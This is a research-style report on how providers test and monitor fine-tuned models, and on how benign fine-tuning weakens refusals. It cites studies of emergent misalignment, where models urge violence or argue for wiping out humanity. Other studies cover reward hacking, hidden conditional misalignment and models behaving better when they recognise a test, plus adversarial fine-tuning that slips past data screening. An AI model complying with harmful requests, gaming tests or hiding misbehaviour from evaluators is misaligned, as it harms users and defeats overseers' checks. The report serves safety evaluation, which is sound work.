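Microsoft's tool reports a slightly different figure, the defect rate, which is the share of answers whose severity exceeds a threshold. Microsoft used a severity scale from 0 to 7 when it checked the tool's judge. If ten answers scored 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 on that scale, the defect rate would be 30% with a threshold of 3 and 20% with a threshold of 5. Customers can adjust the threshold to suit their field.

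### Filters and monitoring once the model is in use

The platform can still check a model's prompts and answers after the model is approved for use. Microsoft filters both in real time, for original and fine-tuned models. The thresholds for these filters are configurable, unlike those for the checks before approval.

Microsoft also uses algorithms to look for repeated behaviour that suggests abuse. When they find it, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and Microsoft employees may also read flagged material. If Microsoft finds severe or repeated abuse, it can limit or suspend the customer's access.

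Some large customers can apply for terms under which Microsoft does not store their prompts and answers for human review. An insurer might want this because claimants' letters contain medical details. Microsoft may still review the traffic automatically as it passes through, but its staff would have less evidence to investigate a problem.

Amazon uses classifiers to detect harmful content in prompts and answers on Bedrock. It says these checks may cover traffic from models that customers have fine-tuned there, and that the process is fully automated, with no human review.

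Customers can configure some of Google's filters to block harmful answers from Gemini, and Google Cloud also lists filters that customers cannot configure. These filters sit outside the model, and Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that they do not directly influence its behaviour.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) as safeguards for the company's API in general, but does not specify how they apply to fine-tuned models. OpenAI also encourages businesses to attach an optional safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing their name. If a policyholder tried to misuse an insurer's assistant, OpenAI could trace the requests to that user and would be less likely to disrupt the service for everyone else.

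### What the providers leave out

OpenAI and Microsoft do not publish the test requests in their release gates. They have a good reason, because a customer who knew the requests could train a model to refuse those and little else. That reason is weaker for other details they leave out, such as the number of requests in each category, how many times the system sends each one, and how it chooses the standing instructions.

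Neither company publishes its thresholds either, so a customer who learns that a model passed the gate cannot tell whether it complied with 1% of the harmful requests or 10%. The companies also don't publish how often their gates block an acceptable model or pass an unsafe one. It is unclear how customers would find out that a test had changed. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported failing with a dataset and settings that had passed before.

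The published categories also have gaps. If the insurer's assistant began helping policyholders make false claims, OpenAI's illicit category should cover it, but none of Microsoft's four categories clearly does. Even within a category, Microsoft acknowledges that the hate and unfairness measure in its customer tool covers some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity and nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. The tool also works best in English. The release gate uses Microsoft's built-in safety metrics, so it may have similar limits.

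Neither company lists a category for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's illicit category may include requests for such help, but it concerns whether the model gives forbidden advice, not whether the advice would work. Fine-tuning on specialist data could make a model more capable in a dangerous field without changing how often it refuses.

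The 13 categories also describe what a model writes, but some models are agents, which carry out tasks through other software. OpenAI lets customers train models to make function calls, which are requests to another program to do something. The insurer could train its assistant this way to approve payments. If the assistant then changed a policyholder's bank details on a stranger's instructions, it might not produce any text that belongs in one of the categories. Microsoft's customer tool can simulate conversations, searches, summaries and rewriting, but its list of supported scenarios does not include agents.

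## How often does fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals, and why?

In a November 2026 test, 84 of 138 models complied with harmful requests clearly more often after training on ordinary, harmless public datasets, even though their internal states still distinguished those requests from harmless ones.

### The first experiments, in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could undo most of its refusals. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The model's answers scored 5 on 1.8% of the requests before fine-tuning and on 88.8% after five passes over the ten examples.

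Fine-tuning Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on ten examples raised the share of harmful requests it helped with from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty examples raised it to 80%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the fine-tuned models had become willing to help with harmful requests in general.

The researchers also trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly.

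Both models' refusals weakened more on fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning than in other categories. That is a problem for a motor insurer, because users are more likely to ask its assistant about fraud than about weapons.

Both models are now obsolete, so these rates say little about what a customer would see today.

### The November 2026 study

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, by Gongce Cao, Mingyang Lyu and colleagues, covers newer models and uses only harmless training data. The researchers used eight chat models with released weights, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, and five public datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with helpful answers. GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each teach a single skill.

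They trained every model on 1,600 examples from each dataset, using low-rank adaptation, and ran each job three times with different random settings. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also retrained all the weights of two of the original models on the three instruction datasets, which added 18 more.

Each model then received 288 harmful requests, and a judge model labelled its answers. The researchers counted a model's refusals as weakened if its harmful compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points.

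| Original model | Harmful compliance before | After instruction datasets | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | Maths 24–36%; medical 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10–36% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
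| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights retrained | 0.7% | 54–84% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights retrained | 3.1% | 41–71% | Not tested |

Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 models (61%), but this share depends on which datasets the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often customers' fine-tuning jobs weaken refusals. With low-rank adaptation, refusals weakened in 63 of the 72 models trained on instruction datasets, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on maths and medical questions. They weakened in all 18 of the fully retrained models.

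For example, when asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B gave a numbered plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after the same amount of maths training.

The three exceptions were all versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths problems. Nothing obvious about the data explains why their refusals weakened when those of seven other models trained on the same problems did not. A provider therefore can't approve a fine-tuning job just because its data teaches a narrow skill.

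### Data and settings that predict larger losses

Earlier work also found that fine-tuning on some narrow tasks weakens refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2's harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of chat conversations, and to 15.4% after training on database queries. Training on maths problems raised it only to 3.3%. The rate for Google's Gemma never went above 3% after training on any of the same three tasks.

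The insurer's letters are hard to classify from this evidence. They cover one line of business, like a narrow task, but the replies are free-form prose written to fulfill the customer's request, like those in the instruction datasets.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples could raise a model's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to as high as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in the same experiments, so a customer who checked only how well the model did its ordinary work might not notice a problem.

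Training settings also matter. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger, generally led to more harmful answers. Smaller batches, where the model sees fewer examples before each adjustment, generally had the same effect. Extra passes over the data did not necessarily increase harmful answers. The researchers suspected that too many passes made the model worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

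Retraining all the weights did more damage than low-rank adaptation in both models where Cao and colleagues compared the two. But Guo and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation helped with small datasets and helped less as the datasets grew.

### Does the model still recognise a harmful request?

A fine-tuned model might comply with a harmful request because its internal state no longer marks the request as harmful, or because that information is still there but doesn't lead to a refusal. A refusal test gives the same result in both cases, so Cao and colleagues used a linear probe to tell them apart.

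As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, for every token. A linear probe turns that list into a single score:

score = w · h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding number in w, adds the results, and adds a constant, b. The researchers chose w and b so that 432 harmful requests scored high in the original model and 432 harmless ones scored low. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to different requests in the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, their scores would have overlapped.

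They measured this in two ways. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

**Retention** shows how much of the original gap between the two groups remains:

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores within the groups

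retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

Suppose the averages are 20 points apart in the original model and the spread is 2, so d′ is 10. After fine-tuning, the averages are 12 points apart and the spread is 3, so d′ is 4 and retention is 0.4. AUROC would still be close to 1 because the two groups would hardly overlap, so retention can reveal a change that barely registers in AUROC.

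The researchers took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model's answer. These positions differ because chat software inserts a few formatting tokens after the request to mark the start of the model's turn.

At the end of the request, the distinction survived in all 138 models, even the Ministral model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. AUROC was at least 0.9987, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13.

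Just before the answer, however, models with weakened refusals had a median retention of 0.38, compared with 0.87 for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. Across all the models, retention was lower where harmful compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings).

One request asked for tools to collect email addresses from websites. It was scored on a scale where 0 is the original Llama-3.1-8B's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the request's last token, the score was 0.84 before training on Alpaca and 0.90 after. Just before the answer, the score was 0.65 before training and 0.01 after, and the trained model complied.

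Fine-tuning therefore left recognition almost intact on these requests, so forgetting, which Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 as a possible cause, does not explain the lost refusals. The result is less clear for harmful and harmless requests from other sources, where models with weakened refusals retained a median of 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 before the answer. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

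Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that a few safety examples could restore a model's refusals. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase could cut harmful answers by 50% with no further training. The phrase adds no knowledge about what is harmful, so the model must still have had that knowledge after fine-tuning.

### Why the refusals weaken

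One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model can appear safe even though its refusals are easy to undo. Qi and colleagues found in their 2024 paper that Llama 2 began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version without safety training answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

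Researchers tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing the first few tokens of a model's answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with a penalty for changing the first five tokens. After training on chat summaries, the model complied with 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% without the penalty, and its summaries were nearly as good. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in Llama 2.

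The probe results are also consistent with this explanation, since the change appeared at the point where the model chooses its first word. But in five of the eight models it was already visible halfway through the layers, so the damage probably shows in the opening words without being limited to them. Developers may also be able to train refusals that extend beyond the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe content 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

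A second explanation is that training on a new task moves the model's weights in directions that may partly overlap with those that support refusals. In a simple version of this idea, a few unusual examples in the customer's data cause most of the damage to refusals. Guo and colleagues tested that by training on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so removing the unusual examples would not have solved the problem.

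Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a more subtle version. The new task may at first push the weights in directions that have nothing to do with refusals. As training continues, however, its path bends towards the few sensitive directions. In their model, drift in those directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the path bends. The damage grows with the square of the drift:

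damage ∝ λ(γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

Here λ measures how sensitive the model's safe behaviour is to drift. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

The formula applies only early in training, and the main proof assumes an original model that behaves exactly as its developer intended. The November study gives the formula little support. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 training steps, 18 after 50 and 22 after 200. The increase doubled and then levelled off, with no sixteenfold jump. This doesn't disprove the theory, which measures damage differently and may describe only the first few steps.

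The third explanation is that training on helpful answers makes the model more compliant in general. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples designed to make a model prioritize obedience removed most of its refusals. Guo and colleagues examined which words a model was likely to produce at each layer. After harmless fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew through the later layers, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger.

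This would explain why varied instructions weaken refusals more than exam questions do. But the maths dataset also contains only helpful answers, and most models trained on it kept refusing, so training data without refusals is not enough to cause the problem. Perhaps the model has to learn to comply with many kinds of request, although that would not explain what happened to OLMo.

The explanations are compatible. Training could make a model more obliging by changing weights that also support refusals, and the change would show in the first words of its responses. The first-words explanation has the strongest evidence because when researchers protected those words, the refusals mostly survived.

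### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause bad behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including suggestions to use violence to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity. They named this effect **emergent misalignment**, meaning that training on a narrow, flawed task produces bad behaviour in areas the training data did not cover.

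*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the training set contained 6,000 examples. When Betley's team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

The original rates depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports both figures and repeats the experiment with a larger test. It confirms the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 models with released weights, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one.

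Flawed advice can have a stronger effect than flawed code. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice, though their test included questions about harm and safety that were close to the training material. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

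Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the most careful comparison between models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 flawed datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, which showed almost no effect.

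Their measure is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives users in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average.

| Original model | Average Δ | Change in refusal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
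| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates hardly changed, and two of the Gemma models refused slightly more often while behaving much worse. Emergent misalignment is therefore a separate problem from lost refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests.

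Part of Ministral's high score may reflect incompetence, because the model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because its unusual design limited what low-rank adaptation could change. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original recipe, produced an average rate of zero on the original eight questions in these models, although it did increase discrimination.

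Researchers disagree about whether model size matters. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, and consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that bad behaviour learned from code spreads because "behave badly in general" is an easier pattern for a model to learn than "behave badly only when writing code". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers evidence that the general pattern exists before fine-tuning. Blocking a small set of internal directions during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding the same directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent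 Ideology* (2026) mentions a rival explanation, in which strengthening one feature inside a model also strengthens others that share the same internal space.

Milder training seems to reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. They also found that cutting the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the task performance.

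Mixing in good data helps less than it first appears to. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when the researchers told it to format its answers like code. With 20% insecure code and the same formatting instruction, the rate was still 22.3%. They also found that GPT-4.1, trained on the security-course version of the data, misbehaved when a question mentioned an educational purpose, although that version had seemed reassuring in a 2025 comparison.

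A business could cause this by accident. If some of the insurer's old letters misled claimants about what their policies covered, training on them might make the assistant deceptive about other things, perhaps only in conversations that resemble a claim. None of these studies tested insurance letters, but they did test bad medical and financial advice, which is similar.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

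Much less is known about how reinforcement fine-tuning affects refusals. The experiments on lost refusals described here all used supervised fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues note that they did not test reinforcement learning.

Domingues and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) led to emergent misalignment. In one case, this happened during reinforcement learning on a developer's own production tasks. A customer's badly designed grader might have the same effect, even if every training prompt is harmless.

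Training a model on its own answers may disturb it less than training it on answers from another source. Dubiński and colleagues found that supervised training on answers the model had written itself tended to leave less hidden misalignment, though some remained. They chose this set-up partly because it resembles reinforcement learning, though only approximately.

Reinforcement fine-tuning was also the only method on Microsoft's May list for GPT-5, the most capable OpenAI model that Microsoft's customers could train, so there is the least evidence on how fine-tuning affects that model's refusals.

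## How well do these tests detect weakened safeguards?

Refusal tests usually detect when a model refuses far fewer harmful requests than before. They are much less reliable at detecting small drops, and they can miss harmful behaviour that appears only in languages or kinds of conversation they don't cover. Data screening can't detect when harmless training data will weaken a model's safeguards, because the data contains nothing prohibited.

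### What data screening misses

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) followed roughly the process a careful business might use. They used a guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to screen ordinary instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, and removed 26 items. They then fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 examples.

The same guard classified the model's answers to 291 harmful requests. It flagged 5.2% of the Korean answers before training and 17.9% afterwards, even though the training data had passed the guard's check.

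Checking each training example more carefully might not help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports on models trained on examples that were all acceptable in their own setting, then tested in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. In tests on gender equality, the models gave misaligned answers 0.6–3.4% of the time before training and 29.2–51.1% afterwards. In tests on privacy, the rate rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Similarly, an insurer's assistant trained to ask for medical details in injury claims, where they are relevant, might also ask for them when someone reports a cracked windscreen.

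Screening can also miss deliberate attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) covers eight known ways to weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning that basic content moderation of the training data could not detect.

Screening training files still helps stop those full of openly harmful material. But the test after training is the main way to find out whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

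### The 150-checkpoint study

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a refusal test's result changes when nothing important about the model has changed. The researchers did this work at Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each and excluding any questions about safety. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes over the data, which produced 100 checkpoints. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions produced another 50.

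Each checkpoint then received 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test with ten requests in each of 44 categories. A judge model decided whether each answer gave substantial help.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the results |
|---|---|
| Random seed | In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of requests after training with one seed and 82% with another |
| Repeated tests of one checkpoint | Results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
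| Sampling temperature, 0 or 0.7 | Llama's average was always higher at 0.7; Mistral showed no clear difference |
| Number of passes over the data | Harmful compliance kept rising or stayed at its new, higher level |
| Source of the training answers | Llama's own answers did much less damage than the datasets' answers |
| Metric: toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests | Mistral's answers became more toxic on average; Llama's changed little, although it complied more often |

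Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, so any of the seeds would have revealed the loss of safeguards. But differences between seeds can mislead a researcher comparing two fine-tuned models. If one Llama model scored 73% and the other 82%, a researcher might credit the first with a better training method when only the seed differed. The temperature result has the same weakness, since the ranges for Llama at temperatures 0 and 0.7 overlapped and a researcher with only one model at each setting could have reached the opposite conclusion.

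*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, the study of 138 fine-tuned models by Cao and colleagues, shows that newer models also vary between seeds. For the same model and dataset, harmful compliance rates differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations with low-rank adaptation, refusals counted as weakened with one seed but not with another. An insurer that retrains its assistant on the same letters therefore needs to test it again, even if it changes no settings.

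The choice of metric matters because a model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful text. In one SORRY-Bench prompt, a user requests insults for a relative at Easter dinner. The fine-tuned Llama answered with a vague remark about the economy, while Mistral produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, but a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave Llama's answer 0.04 and Mistral's 0.90. Llama also responded inconsistently to a request to insult Asian students, rebuking the user on one attempt and producing xenophobic abuse on another.

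Fraser and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4o mini, which they trained through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned versions complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had built protections into the service, and the job log included a safety evaluation that lasted about 13 minutes. But they couldn't separate the effect of those protections from that of training. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten requests in the test, and the researchers dropped those requests.

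Even so, when the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini did comply, its answers were sometimes more harmful than the original model's. One included a death threat connected with voting, and the original had produced nothing similar. A lower rate of compliance with harmful requests can therefore hide an increase in how severe the harmful answers are.

### Keyword matching and judge models

The cheapest way to score a refusal test is to search each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", but this detects harmful compliance poorly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe. It missed most of the unsafe answers and most soft refusals, in which a model declines without using a stock phrase.

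A judge model reads the whole answer. In that study, the judge was a Claude model, and it agreed closely with a human reader on whether answers were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two judges agreed on 95.2% of answers in the same study, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. Most of the answers were safe, so two judges who labelled almost every answer safe would also have agreed most of the time. Disagreement on about 5% of answers is also large if the tester is trying to measure a rise of a few percentage points in unsafe answers.

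Keyword matching works better for detecting over-refusal, because outright refusals of harmless requests usually use familiar wording. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which keyword matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators. For fine-tuned Gemma models, measured over-refusal was usually lower with Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 than with keyword matching.

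Judges can also mistake a change of style for a change in safety. To check this, Nikkumbh and colleagues had people read Korean answers without knowing which model wrote each one. For one pair of models, the guard measured a 14.1-percentage-point rise in harmful answers. Three native speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. One of the researchers, who read smaller samples, detected no rise.

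The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. If the new model's style caused that entire increase, correcting for it would reduce the average rise on harmful requests from 12.7 points to 7.2. Fine-tuning probably did weaken safety, but the guard's results overstated the loss.

Other judges might not have been better. In Korean, the guard only just reached the target that Nikkumbh and colleagues set, 80% agreement with human labels (24 of 30). None of the three alternatives they tried reached it.

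*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that three judges agreed with a fourth on 85–91% of compliance labels. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from models trained with low-rank adaptation and 93.3% of those from models with all their weights retrained. The fully retrained models' answers were less fluent. No human checked those labels, and judges from different companies can still make the same mistake.

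LLM judges have difficulty assessing answers on the insurer's subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. Judges also have difficulty with unfamiliar writing. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of answers from models under deliberate attack, they often did little better than chance.

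### Deflections and partial answers

Many answers are neither a refusal nor full compliance. Suppose someone asks the insurer's assistant how to fake a whiplash injury. It might reply with a lecture on honesty, or describe some symptoms and add a warning. Researchers have different rules for counting such answers:

| Test | Deflection, such as a lecture or a change of subject | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
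| Cao and colleagues | Safe | Harmful if it has some substance, even with a disclaimer |
| Fraser and colleagues | Safe | Harmful if it gives substantial, direct help |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | Depends on the guard's label | Harmful if the guard labels it "Unsafe" or "Controversial" |

Test results also depend on the number of attempts per request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sampled eight responses to each of 647 harmful requests and labeled deflections separately. It counted a request as answered if the model complied even once. By that rule, Gemma-4-31B answered 9.3% of the requests, but its average compliance rate per response could have been much lower, because a request answered once in eight attempts counts the same as one answered every time.

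Some judges have only two labels, which can hide the problem altogether. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to detect successful attacks. It reported success on 61–70% of ordinary harmless requests, where there was nothing harmful to obtain. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was almost exactly the share of answers that weren't refusals, so a deflection would count as a successful attack.

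### How many requests does a test need?

Even a perfect judge can't prevent errors caused by chance. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the true harmful compliance rate of the insurer's assistant from 2% to 8%. The release gate sends 100 harmful requests and fails any model that complies with more than 10%. If each answer has an independent 8% chance of being compliant, the number of compliant answers, X, follows a binomial distribution. The chance of passing is the total probability of getting 0 to 10 such answers:

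P(X ≤ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 10

= 0.82

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from 100. The model passes about four times in five, even though its harmful compliance rate has quadrupled.

The gate is working as designed, since 8% is below the limit. But a small test can also pass a model that is over the limit. By the same formula, a model with a true rate of 12% would pass one time in three.

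To detect the rise itself, the tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. A standard formula gives the number of requests each model needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the original rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With the example's rates:

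n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0736) / 0.0036 = 203

So the tester needs about 200 requests for each model. Working backwards confirms this. With 200 requests each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0932 / 200) = 0.0216, or 2.16 percentage points. The expected rise of 6 points is therefore 2.78 standard errors, which is 0.82 above the detection threshold of 1.96. A normally distributed result would exceed the threshold 79% of the time. With only 100 requests each, the chance of detection drops to about 50%.

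The formula is approximate because it treats small counts as a smooth curve, and a common correction raises the answer to about 240. However, the comparison is more sensitive if both models answer the same requests. McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used, counts only the requests where the two models' results differ.

Suppose that in a test of 100 requests, the original model complies with 2 and the fine-tuned model complies with those 2 plus 6 more. If training had no effect, the probability that all six changes would go in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03, which would normally count as a detection. If the fine-tuned model instead refuses one of the original 2 and complies with 7 new ones, it still complies with 8 in total, but the probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is 0.07, which normally wouldn't count as a detection.

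Detecting such a rise separately in each of OpenAI's 13 categories would take about 2,600 requests per model, which is feasible for an automated test. But extra requests reduce only the error due to chance, so they would not correct for a judge that consistently overrates harm in one language.

### Behaviour outside the test

A safety test in one language can miss weakened safeguards in another. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected no change in the share of English answers that the guard flagged, while the share in Korean more than tripled. The Korean share rose just as much when they removed all the Korean examples from the training data. The share also rose in languages that were never in the data, including by 11.7 points in Thai, although no person checked the guard's labels there. A motor insurer with Thai-speaking customers could train its assistant only on English letters, pass an English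 test and still release a less safe model.

Much less is known about long conversations. Fraser et al., Cao et al. and Nikkumbh et al. all measured answers to single requests, and Cao et al. also limited each answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. None of these results show whether a model that refuses a fraudulent request at first would still refuse after twenty messages about a real claim. Microsoft's simulated conversations may catch some of these failures.

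None of the three studies tested tool use either, so they can't show how often fine-tuning leads an agent to take harmful actions, such as changing a policyholder's bank details for a stranger.

There is better evidence that some behaviour appears only in certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment in models trained on insecure code, even when that code made up only 5% of the training mixture. For the insurer, the most revealing test request might therefore look like a real claim letter, and a general-purpose refusal test is unlikely to include one.

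A model could also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with customers. A list of blunt requests for bombs and malware doesn't look much like an insurer's normal traffic, so it might be easy to recognise. Researchers can look for signs of this in the reasoning that some models write before answering. Cao and colleagues switched that reasoning off in the Qwen models that had it, and Fraser and colleagues did not investigate whether their models recognised the tests. It is unclear whether this affected either set of results.

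A test can also give a misleading result if it leaves out the cue that triggers bad behaviour. The model can then pass even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

### False alarms

Customers often complain on OpenAI's developer forum about the company's fine-tuning checks. These complaints are anecdotal. Other people can't see the training files, customers whose jobs go smoothly have little reason to post, and some of the blocked files may have broken OpenAI's rules.

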